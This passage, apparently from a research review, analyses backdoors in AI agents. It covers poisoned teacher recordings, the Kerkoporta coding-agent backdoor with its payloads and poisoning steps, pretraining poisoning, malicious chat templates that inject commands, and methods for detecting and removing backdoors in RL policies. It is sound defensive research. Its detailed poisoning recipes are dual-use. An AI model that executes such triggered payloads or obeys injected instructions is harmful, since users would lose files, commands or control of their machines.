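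An attacker may not have to supply recordings. Developers often let a strong "teacher" model explore websites and tools, then use its recordings to train a cheaper "student". Boisvert and colleagues put a prompt injection where the teacher would read it. The teacher obeyed, and fine-tuning on the resulting recordings gave the student a backdoor triggered by the same text. Before fine-tuning, the student leaked data in 17% of customer-service tests and 41% of web tests when it met that text. Fine-tuning raised these rates to 100% and 91.7%. A student fine-tuned on clean recordings would have been a better control, because the student completed only 0.6% of its web tasks before fine-tuning and may have been too incompetent to obey reliably.

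### Teaching a coding agent a harmful tool call

In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) attacked newer models that write out their reasoning before they act. The attacker fine-tunes an open model to work as a coding agent, publishes it and has no control over it afterwards. The trigger is a keyword in a file's name or contents, so it enters the context when the agent inspects a project. One payload deletes the project's files, another forwards every command the user later types, and the third opens the computer to remote control.

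To get clean data, the experimenters had a larger model solve about 2,400 coding tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for coding agents. They then made poisoned copies of some of the recordings:

1. They inserted the trigger into a tool result partway through the task.
2. They rewrote the model's next turn. Its reasoning now mentions the trigger, and its tool call carries out the payload.
3. They added a turn in which the model notes that the payload is done. Without it, the agent might issue the payload over and over. If the payload deletes the files, the recording ends here, and otherwise the agent finishes the user's task.
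4. They paired each poisoned recording with a clean twin that has the same history but no trigger and no payload.

For the step after the trigger, training on a pair minimises

−log π(a⁺ | δ(s)) − log π(a | s)

where a is the original, harmless turn. Because s and δ(s) differ only in the trigger, the model can't make both terms small by linking the payload to something else in the tool result, such as a long list of files. False activations were indeed rare. They occurred in only one of twelve combinations of model, payload and poisoning rate, in 5% of runs. Syros and colleagues don't report what happens without the twins, so it isn't clear how much of this is due to them.

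Here β is the number of poisoned recordings divided by the number of clean originals. With one twin per poisoned recording, the poisoned share of the training data is β / (1 + 2β). At β = 50%, the attacker trains on 2,400 originals, 1,200 poisoned recordings and 1,200 twins, so a quarter of the data is poisoned.

The table gives the range of success rates across two models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, and the three payloads. The first row covers only the payload that forwards commands.

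| β | New tasks similar to the training tasks | Five unfamiliar code repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Above zero in some cases | 0% |
| 25% | 85.9–100% | 32.7–63.4% |
| 50% | 85.9–100% | 84.1–94.8% |

At β = 25%, results were erratic on unfamiliar repositories. The smaller model forwarded the user's commands in 95% of runs on one repository and in none on another. An attacker who tested only on familiar tasks would miss this variation and think that the rate was high enough.

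These rates count only the runs in which the agent came across the trigger. In the case with 94.8% success, the agent came across it in 90 of 100 runs, and the payload worked in 85. An attacker who left the keyword in a project could therefore expect a success rate closer to 85%.

### What reinforcement learning restores

Fine-tuning on the poisoned data made the models worse at ordinary coding. Syros and colleagues repaired this with a short stage of reinforcement learning. The model attempts each task eight times, a program checks the results, and the algorithm raises the probability of attempts that score above the group's average. The table shows average scores on two coding benchmarks, in per cent.

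| Model | Benchmark | Original | Poisoned | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0 | 24.1 | 35.6 |
| 4 billion | SWE-bench Verified | 42.9 | 38.1 | 40.9 |
| 9 billion | TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| 9 billion | SWE-bench Verified | 54.3 | 47.4 | 47.3 |

The backdoor survived this training, with its success rate on unfamiliar repositories rising from 94.8% to 96.2% in the smaller model and falling from 84.1% to 83.8% in the larger one. Boisvert and colleagues found a similar result with their customer-service agent, whose task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3% while the attack's success rate stayed above 99%. Their explanation is that the reward depends only on completing the task and the trigger never appears during training, so nothing discourages the hidden behaviour.

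Syros and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning recovers most or all of the lost performance. That is fair for the smaller model, but the larger one recovered almost nothing by these averages. It comes close to the original only if runs that exceeded the time limit are excluded, and a user would notice those runs too. The smaller model outscored the original on TerminalBench-Lite, but the comparison isn't fair because the original had no extra reinforcement learning.

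### The reasoning carries the backdoor

Syros and colleagues also tested the attack after removing the sentences about the trigger and payload from the poisoned recordings. With β at 50%, its success rate on unfamiliar repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero in the larger one. On familiar tasks, the attack still succeeded 60.9% of the time in the larger model.

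A plausible reason is that a reasoning model chooses its action in two stages. If c is the reasoning it writes first, then

π(a⁺ | δ(s)) = Σ_c π(c | δ(s)) π(a⁺ | δ(s), c)

A model that has not learned to mention the trigger in its reasoning will usually reason about its next step as normal, and its tool call then follows from that reasoning. Training the model to write a sentence about the trigger makes the harmful call the natural continuation, but that sentence could also reveal the attack to anyone who reads the reasoning.

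Syros and colleagues treat the version without these sentences as an adaptation of BadAgent and conclude that the older method fails on modern models. The comparison may be unfair. The example recording that Wang and colleagues print in *BadAgent* includes a statement in the agent's thoughts that it has detected the trigger. If the rest of their poisoned data included similar statements, the adaptation left out part of the original attack.

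### Other harnesses

The backdoor also worked in harnesses that the attacker had not used in training, though less often. In this comparison, the attack on the smaller model succeeded 97.0% of the time in Claude Code, 74.0% in an open-source harness called Pi and 37.3% in OpenAI's Codex. The figures for the larger model were 91.0%, 77.0% and 63.0%. Codex expects the agent to wrap its commands differently, which probably explains the larger drop there. In some cases the backdoor failed completely, as on one repository where the smaller model's backdoor worked every time in Claude Code but never in Pi or Codex.

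An attacker can also restrict the backdoor to one harness on purpose. Syros and colleagues trained models to act only if the trigger was present and the harness offered a particular tool. With the tool available, the attack succeeded 62.8% of the time in the smaller model and 95.0% in the larger one. It never succeeded when they removed the tool or switched to Pi.

### Poison in the pretraining data

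The attacks described so far all plant the backdoor during fine-tuning. A language model's first and longest stage of training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict text collected mostly from the web. Its developer then post-trains it to follow instructions and use tools. An attacker who can only publish web pages might be able to influence pretraining but not post-training.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted this way would survive later training on clean data. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, of which at most 0.1% were poison. They then used clean data to turn the models into command-line agents in three stages: imitation of good answers, training on safety preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line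 tasks. The backdoor's payload downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it, so the attacker can change what the payload does at any time. Because the researchers added the poisoned documents to the corpus themselves, they did not test whether such pages would get past a developer's filters.

The study compared two kinds of document. A demonstration is an invented chat in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant answers with the payload. A declaration states the rule linking the trigger to the payload as a fact, for example in a changelog, a forum answer or a manual page. Declarations worked far better. In the largest model, their success rate with one trigger was 92.7%, compared with 3.2% for demonstrations. With another trigger, the rates were 10.5% and 0.0%.

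Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training easily overwrites a habit of answering in a certain way but leaves a false belief uncorrected. The chat format may also matter, because the demonstrations used 32 formats but not the finished agent's, which an outside attacker wouldn't know. Fine-tuning attacks also rely on demonstrations, but there the attacker can show the model the agent's own format late in training.

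### One attempt or thirty-two

The 92.7% success rate is for a trigger made of ordinary text, a file path containing the name of a targeted company, which the company's own staff could supply unknowingly. The 10.5% rate is for a string of rare characters that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. Both figures count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the payload. The table also gives the share of single attempts that produced it, for models trained on declarations at β = 0.1% and averaged over three training runs.

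| Parameters | Ordinary text, any of 32 | Ordinary text, one attempt | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues justify counting any of 32 attempts by pointing out that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But repeating one prompt isn't the same as reaching many users. One of their 4-billion-parameter models produced the payload in 3.96% of single attempts with the rare string. If every prompt had that chance, 32 attempts would succeed at least once on

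1 − (1 − 0.0396)³² ≈ 73%

of prompts. The measured figure was 20.0%, so the successes must cluster on a minority of prompts. An attacker whose trigger reaches 32 different, randomly chosen prompts would have about a 73% chance of at least one success, while most individual prompts would never work however often the agent repeated them. The published measure therefore understates the danger to a large group of users and overstates the danger to someone who meets the trigger once.

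In both measures, success means the payload appeared in the agent's output. Hu and colleagues didn't run the commands, but a language model judged a sample of them and rated at least 93.7% as working.

The gap between the two triggers is also hard to interpret because the experimenters tested them on different requests. The ordinary-text prompts ask the agent to set up a system, and the printed example mentions a remote setup script. For the rare string, the experimenters excluded requests to download or install anything. An agent that is already going to fetch a script only has to use the attacker's address, whereas one that is searching log files has to abandon its task. The experimenters also didn't test setup requests with another company's path, so the study doesn't show that the company's name is what activates the payload.

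Success rose with model size for both triggers, and Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at keeping rare associations through post-training. If the trend continued, the largest commercial models would be even more vulnerable. However, the evidence covers only three model sizes, all small, and results varied widely between training runs. With the ordinary-text trigger, success rates for the three 1.7-billion-parameter models ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. With the rare string, a separate model of that size reached 20.8%, more than twice the rate of any model of the same size in the main experiment, although its corpus held a tenth as many poisoned documents.

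The evidence for very low poisoning rates is weaker. At β = 0.0005%, or 2,500 poisoned documents, the largest model produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts with the rare-string trigger, and in 0.07% of individual attempts. At a poisoning rate twenty times as high, the share of prompts was lower, at 0.8%. Each result comes from one training run. The model never produced the payload on the same prompts without the trigger, so some of the backdoor survived, but an attacker couldn't rely on it. In five further runs with 250 poisoned documents each, the finished agents never produced the payload.

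### How much poison an agent backdoor needs

The poisoning rates in these studies run from 0.00005% to 50% largely because they are shares of different things.

| Attack | What the attacker must do | Poisoned examples | β, and what it is a share of | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadAgent | Fine-tune and release a model | At most 500 | 50% of the fine-tuning data | 85–100% on similar tasks |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Supply recordings | 100 | 2.5% of the number of clean recordings | 97.1% on similar tasks |
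| Kerkoporta | Fine-tune and release a model | About 1,200 | 50% of the number of clean recordings | 84.1–94.8% on unfamiliar repositories |
| Hu and colleagues, ordinary text | Get documents into the pretraining corpus | About 500,000 | 0.1% of pretraining tokens | 50.9% per attempt |
| Hu and colleagues, rare string | Get documents into the pretraining corpus | About 500,000 | 0.1% of pretraining tokens | 1.8% per attempt |

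The attack with the 0.1% rate thus used about 400 times as many poisoned examples as the one with the 50% rate. The documents were much shorter than recordings of whole coding tasks, but the percentages are still a poor guide to which attack takes fewer resources.

The sharpest apparent conflict is between 97.1% success with 100 recordings and no success in Kerkoporta at β = 10%, or about 240 recordings. Boisvert and colleagues tested on new tasks from the same benchmark that supplied their training data. On comparable tasks, Kerkoporta's backdoor also appeared at low rates in some cases, and it failed completely only on unfamiliar repositories. Most of the extra poisoned data seems to be needed to make the backdoor reliable in new environments. The models, triggers and payloads also differed, so this may not be the whole explanation.

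A more complicated payload also requires more poisoned training data. Matsuoka describes an experiment by Souly and colleagues in which 250 documents were enough to make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger. The number needed hardly changed with the size of the corpus. Hu and colleagues could not implant a backdoor with 250 documents, but their agents had to reproduce a working command containing the attacker's address, even after learning a new task. Matsuoka also describes Back-Reveal, a backdoor that leaks an agent's memory when certain everyday topics come up together. Its developers generated 2,500 training samples for each of 50 triggers, and the backdoor responded to more than 94% of triggered requests.

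As with robots, a low β matters little to an attacker who does the fine-tuning. It matters more to a contributor whose recordings a developer might check, and most to someone who has to get hundreds of thousands of web pages into a corpus.

### Cases outside research

Attackers already publish malicious models, but the documented cases don't involve backdoors learned in training. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, November 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The scan found five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so there may be far fewer victims than the title implies.

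All five misuse the chat template, a small program that ships with the model and assembles the text it reads. In three of them, a phrase in the user's message makes the template add a fake system instruction for any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026), the phrase is a common way to begin a question, and the three models had 482 downloads. They are backdoored agents in the broad sense, with a trigger and a payload, but the backdoor doesn't depend on anything special in the weights. A clean template would remove it, and a clean model given the same instruction might also obey.

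The other two models carry a remote-control program for Windows at the end of the model file, in a part that the loading software never reads. Their publisher later changed the template so that every answer begins with a command that unpacks the program, hoping that users would run the command. This attack has no trigger, so it is malware with a delayed start and not a backdoored policy. Anyone who tested the models before the change would have found nothing wrong with their answers.

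ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case from the same week that didn't require a language model to misbehave. The security company JFrog discovered fake models whose files steal passwords and keys when someone loads them with a setting that trusts the publisher's code. Hugging Face disabled the 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

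Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no case of the complete attack the paper analyses, in which a dormant rule reaches many agents and a later signal makes them do damage together. The review does cite 157 confirmed malicious "skills" (add-on packages for agents) among 98,380 in two public registries, and these too are attacks on the software around the model.

No learned backdoor has been confirmed, but that is weak evidence that none exists. Düzgün's scan looked for suspicious templates and hidden bytes, which anyone can read once they know where to look, and it would not have flagged a model trained with Kerkoporta. But attackers have had little reason to train a backdoor, since a few lines in a template can hijack an agent without any training.

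## Detecting a backdoored policy before use

A backdoor in a policy's weights can't be read the way a malicious chat template can. A tester who receives a finished policy, and perhaps a clean simulator of its task, has to infer the backdoor from the policy's behavior or from patterns in its weights or activations. The tester doesn't know the trigger or the target action, and the policy may not have a backdoor at all. Most of the methods below were built for reinforcement learning policies.

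### How many test runs it takes

Suppose the trigger appears by chance in a share p of test episodes and always works. The chance that n episodes all miss it is (1 − p)^n. To bring this below 5%, the tester needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If a backdoor's trigger appears in one episode in a thousand, testers need 2,995 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing the backdoor activate. If the trigger appears in one episode in a million, they need about 3 million. These numbers double if the backdoor responds to only half of its triggers.

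The tester also has to recognize a triggered failure. If a clean driver crashes in 5% of episodes, 2,995 test drives will include about 150 ordinary crashes, and a single triggered crash may look just like them.

Triggers made of several actions are even harder to find by chance. An opponent with four possible moves can make about 1.05 million different ten-move sequences, so random play would need about 3.1 million attempts to have a 95% chance of producing a particular one. This assumes that only the exact sequence works, but learned backdoors usually respond to a range of similar inputs, and the search methods depend on that wider response.

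### Why image detectors transfer badly

Neural Cleanse, a detector for image classifiers, takes each possible output and searches for the smallest patch that makes the network produce it on almost any image. An output that needs an unusually small patch is suspicious. A policy's outputs are actions, so the search is for a small patch that makes π(a | δ(s)) close to 1 in most states.

Kiourti and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse on their Breakout agents. For the targeted backdoor, it recovered a patch close enough to the real grey square for a person to recognise by eye. For the untargeted backdoor, it produced four different patches, one per action, and none was the real trigger. Neural Cleanse looks for a patch that forces one particular action, which an untargeted trigger doesn't do. With the trigger present, an untargeted Crazy Climber agent spread its actions over several options, and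 a tester who doesn't know the clean policy's usual mix can't tell that this is abnormal.

Two other detectors, spectral signatures and activation clustering, look for poisoned examples in the training data, which the buyer of a finished policy doesn't have. Kiourti and colleagues found that activation clustering failed even with the data, because the poisoned states, 0.025% of the total, were too few to form a separate group.

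Policies also lack the labelled examples that can help when scanning image classifiers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes a tool that uses labels to reduce false alarms in image classifiers. The tool compares the features that a suspected trigger changes with those that normally distinguish two classes, and it improved one scanner's accuracy by 17% to 41%. A driving policy has no list of states with their correct actions, because several actions may be equally good and the harm from a bad one may appear only later.

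### Training an opponent to find the trigger

Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PolicyCleanse*, use the return as the warning sign. Their detector is for two-player games and assumes that a triggered agent soon starts to lose. The suspect policy stays fixed while a new opponent learns to play against it:

1. For the first N steps, the opponent acts and receives the negative of the suspect's reward. N is 40 for four-legged "ant" robots and 10 for humanoids.
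2. The opponent then stands still for 50 steps while the detector adds up the suspect's reward. This gives a triggered agent time to fail.
3. The opponent receives a bonus of 1,000 if the suspect does badly enough and a penalty of 1,000 if it doesn't. PPO then updates the opponent, and the next round begins.

A humanoid does badly enough if it falls over. For ants, the suspect's loss must exceed the median loss from 500 games against a motionless opponent by more than four times a measure of spread that a few unusual games can't distort much.

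A trigger may work from one starting position and fail from another, so the tester repeats the search with different random seeds. If any search finds a trigger, the tester classifies the policy as backdoored.

Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents in each of the four contests used for BackdooRL. They also included backdoors that make the agent act randomly or stand still. The method detected every backdoored agent and flagged no clean ones. A search of 2,500 rounds took about six hours on consumer graphics hardware, far less time than training an agent from scratch.

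It's less clear how many searches a tester should run. In one experiment, three seeds were enough to catch every backdoor, and a single seed caught about 80% in three of the games. But Guo and colleagues also report success rates as low as 11.6% per search for ants. At that rate, a tester would need 25 independent searches for a 95% chance of success. The low figure probably comes from the agents that act randomly or stand still, because they lose less often when triggered.

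An attacker who knows about the detector can evade it by making the triggered agent fail more slowly. Guo and colleagues built such an attack by repeatedly weakening the losing policy until the detector's search found nothing in 5,000 rounds, which took 10 to 13 attempts per game. The evasive backdoors were at least 19.6% less effective, and in three of the four games a triggered agent lost barely more often than usual. This is a real drawback for an attacker who wants a quick defeat, but it would matter less to one who wants a small, repeated advantage or a harm that the game's reward doesn't measure.

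### Searching a tree of moves

Plan2Cleanse replaces the trained opponent with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method familiar from programs that play board games. Chen and colleagues build a tree in which each branch is a sequence of moves by the attacker. The tester can query the policy but needs no access to its weights. Each round of the search has four steps:

1. The search follows the tree from the starting state to a point where it can add a move.
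2. With a set probability, it picks the new move at random from all possible moves. Otherwise, it picks one from the region closest to the best move found so far at that point.
3. The simulator plays out the consequences, with the suspect policy responding as usual.
4. The search updates the value of each earlier move to r⁻ + γ max Q(s′, a′), where r⁻ is the negative of the suspect's reward and the maximum covers the attacker's next moves.

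Taking the maximum makes sense because the tester wants the most damaging sequence, even if the average one is harmless. The tester then replays the most damaging sequences to confirm that they work reliably.

Chen and colleagues tested ants and humanoids in Run to Goal, as well as a controller that assigns phones to base stations in a simulated mobile network. The attacker controls one phone and reports a crafted series of signal measurements. The table gives the percentage of 500 searches that found a trigger, where each search ran for up to 1,000 episodes. The network columns are ordered by how readily the backdoor responds to its trigger.

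| Method | Ant | Humanoid | Network, high | Network, moderate | Network, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 58.6 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| PolicyCleanse | 59.5 | 60.9 | 94.9 | 48.4 | 12.1 |
| Plan2Cleanse | 94.6 | 99.7 | 93.6 | 90.6 | 73.5 |

The 60.9% for PolicyCleanse is consistent with the perfect record that Guo and colleagues reported. It is the share of single searches, run with a smaller budget, that found a backdoor, whereas they counted policies caught by at least one search. Three independent searches, each with a 60.9% chance of success, would catch a backdoor 94% of the time.

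In Ant, random moves did about as well as PolicyCleanse, which suggests that these backdoors respond to many kinds of unusual movement. The Humanoid and network results are better evidence that guided search helps. In the network, detection was harder when the phones were close to a base station, because a strong signal masked the damage.

Chen and colleagues report an average of 46 simulator steps per trigger for humanoids and 384 for ants, compared with 765 and 1,296 for PolicyCleanse. These averages probably understate the work needed to find the first trigger, because once a search has found one, similar triggers are easy to find nearby and bring the average down. Forty-six steps is fewer than five ten-step sequences, yet random play found a trigger in only 3% of humanoid searches.

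For image triggers, the method divides an Atari screen into 49 cells, fills in one cell at a time to match its surroundings, and records whether the agent's action changes. A frame counts only if exactly one cell changes the action. On four backdoored agents, that cell was the trigger's location in 70% to 94% of the counted frames. However, the trigger was already present in a tenth of all frames, so the test can locate a trigger that an attacker is using but can't discover one in a clean simulator. The counts were also small. For one backdoored agent, the method picked the right cell in 14 of 1,000 frames, while for a clean agent it picked the most common cell in 9.

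### Backdoors that give a search no hints

These searches work best when a partly correct trigger has a partial effect, because the search can then improve on it. An attacker can remove these partial effects with a "hard-coded" backdoor, in which an ordinary if-statement switches the agent to a separate losing policy. *PolicyGuard* tests backdoors of this kind. PolicyCleanse had an average AUC of 0.718 on learned backdoors and 0.503 on hard-coded ones. The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored case a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A black-box version of Neural Cleanse also scored 0.5.

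These scores are for individual steps, but PolicyCleanse was designed to judge whole policies, so they may understate its usefulness. The weakness is still plausible, because searching for a trigger is little better than random trials if only an exact match activates the backdoor. A tester who can only send queries to a remote agent also can't check its code for the if-statement. A backdoor made by editing weights can require almost as exact a match. In the InfrectroRL attack, slightly dimming the trigger's pixels can keep the backdoor from activating.

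### Replanning around a known trigger

Plan2Cleanse can also use the triggers it has found to protect the agent after deployment. At each step, it checks whether the opponent's move falls in a region around a known trigger move. If so, it simulates several hundred short futures for a robot, adding random noise to the agent's first few actions, and takes the first action from the simulation with the highest return. The policy's weights don't change, and the agent resumes its normal actions when the danger has passed.

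With the trigger present, backdoored humanoids won 34.7% of games without protection and 53.3% with replanning. A clean agent won 47.0%, so replanning did more than cancel the backdoor: it added a planner that the clean agent didn't have. A clean agent with the same planner would have been a fairer comparison. Ants won only 31.3% with replanning, compared with 40.3% after retraining with PolicyCleanse.

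In Pong, where 1 is a perfect score, replanning raised the score with the trigger present from 0.03 to 0.95. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that retrains the policy instead, which scored 0.96 in the same comparison. Replanning became less effective as the trigger grew, scoring 0.75 with a 5 × 5 pixel patch.

Replacing each action takes about 2,000 simulated steps for the robots and 50 for the mobile network, where the delay averaged 26 milliseconds. The owner therefore needs a reasonably accurate simulator running alongside the agent. Replanning also does not protect against triggers that the earlier search missed, and the Plan2Cleanse paper acknowledges that the search can miss rare ones.

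### Learning from many trained policies

A detector can avoid searching for the trigger if backdoors leave recognisable traces in a policy's weights or responses. To learn those traces, it needs a collection of policies labelled clean or backdoored. TrojAI supplied such collections and ran a series of competitions in which teams submitted detectors to a server that tested them on hidden models. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) applies a simple classifier directly to the weights, in rounds that include reinforcement learning.

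The TrojAI evaluators built several environments for these policies:

- In LavaWorld, the trigger changes every number in the observation by a fixed formula, and the agent then walks into lava.
- In Randomized LavaWorld, the lava squares are scattered at random and the trigger is a cross of five of them.
- Colorful Memory requires the agent to remember an object, and the trigger is a pattern of wall colours.
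- In a modified Safety Gymnasium, a wheeled robot drives at an obstacle when bystanders flank or follow it.

Universal trojan signatures, a method Acharya, Zhou and colleagues published in 2023, looks for traces of a backdoor in states without the trigger. For example, training an agent to enter lava when it sees the trigger may also distort how it values lava when the trigger is absent. According to Reese and colleagues, the detector takes a set of clean states and calculates how much a small change in each input would alter the agent's action scores and its estimate of the state's value, V(s). A second network uses these derivatives and a measure of how random the agent's actions are to classify the policy as clean or backdoored.

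The detector's AUC was 99% on LavaWorld and 98% on Randomized LavaWorld, without any adjustment for the second environment. This is good evidence that it works with a new layout and a new kind of trigger. But the backdoors in both environments send the agent into lava, so the result doesn't show that the signature would reveal a different kind of harm, such as a badly timed merge.

The word "universal" also overstates what this design can do. A LavaWorld observation has 147 numbers, and the detector receives one derivative for each combination of input and output. A policy with different sensors or actions would produce a different number of derivatives, so the tester would have to retrain the detector on new labelled policies. Recurrent policies are a further problem because their response to a state also depends on what came before.

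Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis works best on small models with a reference collection, and much worse on large, complex ones. Detectors that worked on one kind of data often failed on another. The TrojAI evaluators implanted their reinforcement learning backdoors with basic data poisoning, but a real attacker could use a method that leaves fainter traces.

A high AUC doesn't show what score an owner should treat as a warning. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* therefore also reports cross-entropy, which penalises confident errors. The two measures can rank detectors differently. In one TrojAI round, the detector with the best cross-entropy gave only two scores, 0 and 0.92, while another submission from the same team had a higher AUC.

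### When a clean policy fails too

A search for ways to make a policy fail may find a natural weakness instead of a backdoor. For example, Gleave and colleagues' blocker beat an untampered humanoid by lying in a strange position.

To avoid mistaking clean agents for backdoored ones, PolicyCleanse makes the opponent stop after at most 40 unusual steps. A clean agent then has time to recover, while a backdoored agent may remember the trigger and keep failing. The idea is sensible, but the experiment was not a fair test of it, because in three of the four games the backdoored agents had LSTM memories and the clean agents had no memory. A clean agent without memory can't stay confused once the opponent stands still, though it may already be off balance. So the result doesn't show that clean agents with memory would pass.

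A detector that raises no false alarms on 50 clean agents could still have a false alarm rate of nearly 6%. If one downloaded policy in 1,000 were backdoored, that rate would produce about 58 false alarms for every backdoored policy.

Plan2Cleanse found no triggers in clean policies, but the paper doesn't report how many it tested. In backdoored humanoids, the triggers it found were an average distance of 2.5 from the real ones, compared with 3.7 for ordinary movements. This supports the method, but a tester who doesn't know the real trigger can't repeat the check. The signature detector learns to tell backdoored policies from clean ones using labelled examples, so it may misjudge a clean policy with a weakness that none of the examples had.

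A tester with no clean copy of the policy can approximate Kiourti and colleagues' comparison by testing the suspected trigger on both the suspect policy and an independently trained policy for the same task. The second policy doesn't have to be good enough to deploy, but it must come from a trusted source. If only the suspect policy fails, a backdoor is more likely, but an accidental flaw in its training could also cause the failure.

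## Removing or blocking a backdoor in a policy

An owner who suspects a backdoor but can't afford to train a new policy can retrain the existing one to remove the backdoor, clean each observation before the policy receives it, or block suspicious actions before the agent carries them out. Cleaning observations and blocking actions leave the backdoor in the weights, so they protect the agent only while they are in use.

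### Why further training may not help

Fine-tuning without the trigger does nothing to discourage the hidden behaviour, as with the language-model agents that kept their backdoors through reinforcement learning. The probability π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s)) changes only as a side effect of changes elsewhere in the network. The edited switch in InfrectroRL is an extreme case because it outputs zero on ordinary images. The gradient through it is then also zero, so ordinary training leaves it unchanged unless the algorithm also shrinks all weights.

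An owner who knows the trigger can train against it directly. *TMT* (2026) describes a method for vision-language-action models that freezes the backdoored policy π⁺ and trains a copy π̂ to minimise the average of

‖π̂(s) − π⁺(s)‖² + ‖π̂(δ(s)) − π⁺(s)‖²

The first term preserves normal behaviour. The second term, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks, trains the copy to act in a triggered state as the original would without the trigger. To collect matching pairs of observations, the method carries out the same actions in two versions of the environment, one clean and one with the trigger. Most owners don't know the trigger, so they have to find it before they can use this method.

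### Finding the trigger in failed runs

Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SHINE*, look for the trigger in recordings of the agent at work. They assume that an attacker can access any environment the owner can, so the method doesn't need a clean one. It has four steps:

1. The owner records many runs, including failures. A second network learns to predict each run's result and gives every time step a weight. In a failed run, the steps with the largest weights probably contain the trigger.
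2. For those steps, the method searches for a mask that hides as much of the observation as possible without changing the agent's action. The unhidden part is the suspected trigger.
3. For image triggers, the method discards any suspect that covers more than about 5% of the observation, because real triggers are usually small.
4. PPO retrains the policy where triggers still occur. It raises the return while keeping the action probabilities close to the old ones, with a separate limit for states that don't contain the suspected trigger.

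The guarantee has two parts. The return with triggers present should not fall, a condition that even an unchanged policy would meet. For the return J without triggers, Yuan and colleagues state that

|J(π̂) − J(π⁺)| ≤ C · max_s KL(π⁺(· | s) ‖ π̂(· | s))

where π̂ is the retrained policy, C is a constant and KL measures the difference between two sets of action probabilities.

This bound can't hold for every policy. Suppose an agent makes one decision between actions worth 1 and 0 and picks each half the time. If retraining raises the probability of the better action to 51%, the return changes by 0.01 and the KL divergence is 0.0002, a ratio of 50. At 50.1% the ratio is 500, so no fixed C is large enough. A bound with the square root of the KL divergence does hold, so small changes to the policy in clean states still mean small changes in return.

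The table compares SHINE with direct retraining, in which PPO trains the agent in the same triggered environment without looking for the trigger. Each cell gives two results, the first with triggers appearing at random and the second without triggers. The first three rows show scores, and the others show win rates in per cent.

| Task | Backdoored | Direct retraining | SHINE | Clean agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
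| Pong | −0.01 / 0.68 | 0.03 / 0.29 | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.82 / 0.78 |
| Breakout | 16.4 / 22.3 | 20.4 / 21.8 | 28.6 / 25.4 | 19.5 / 27.5 |
| Space Invaders | 108 / 685 | 639 / 723 | 833 / 835 | 836 / 836 |
| StarCraft team (QMIX) | 19.6 / 99.6 | 82.6 / 99.1 | 99.1 / 99.2 | 99.0 / 99.8 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 17.9 / 49.8 | 27.8 / 38.4 | 48.2 / 49.5 | 50.2 / 51.2 |
| Sumo | 10.4 / 29.3 | 23.6 / 23.5 | 32.4 / 33.5 | 34.5 / 35.8 |
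| Run to Goal (ants) | 16.2 / 52.0 | 37.6 / 51.0 | 52.4 / 52.9 | 53.5 / 54.5 |

SHINE brought most agents close to the clean agent's level. Direct retraining helped less and sometimes damaged ordinary play. The Breakout result is weak evidence because the triggers also lowered the clean agent's score, to 19.5, so there was little backdoor to remove. SHINE also raised the clean agent's score with triggers present to 25.0, which suggests much of the gain in Breakout came from extra training.

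SHINE's main drawback is that it can respond only after the attack has succeeded. Yuan and colleagues found that 20 failed runs were enough. That many failures is acceptable in a game but not in a car. SHINE also depends on visible failures, so it would have nothing to analyze if an attack harmed the user without lowering the return.

### Projecting observations onto a safe subspace

Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, leave the policy alone and filter what it observes. The owner runs the policy in a trusted environment without triggers, records the states and finds the d directions u₁, …, u_d in which they vary most. These directions span the "safe subspace". After deployment, the policy receives

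ŝ = μ + Σ_{i=1}^{d} u_i (u_i · (s − μ))

instead of s, where μ is the average clean state. The filter discards everything that points in any other direction.

Suppose a car has two speed readings, one from its wheels and one from a satellite receiver, each measured relative to its average. In clean driving the two readings agree, so all states lie on the line through the origin and (1, 1). Projecting a state onto this line replaces both readings with their mean.

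| Clean state | Trigger adds | Agent would observe | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | (2, −2) | (5, 1) | (3, 3) |
| (3, 3) | (2, 2) | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| (3, 3) | (4, 0) | (7, 3) | (5, 5) |

The filter removes the first trigger completely. It leaves the second unchanged, because (5, 5) looks like ordinary driving at a higher speed. The third is the sum of the other two, and the filter removes only half of it.

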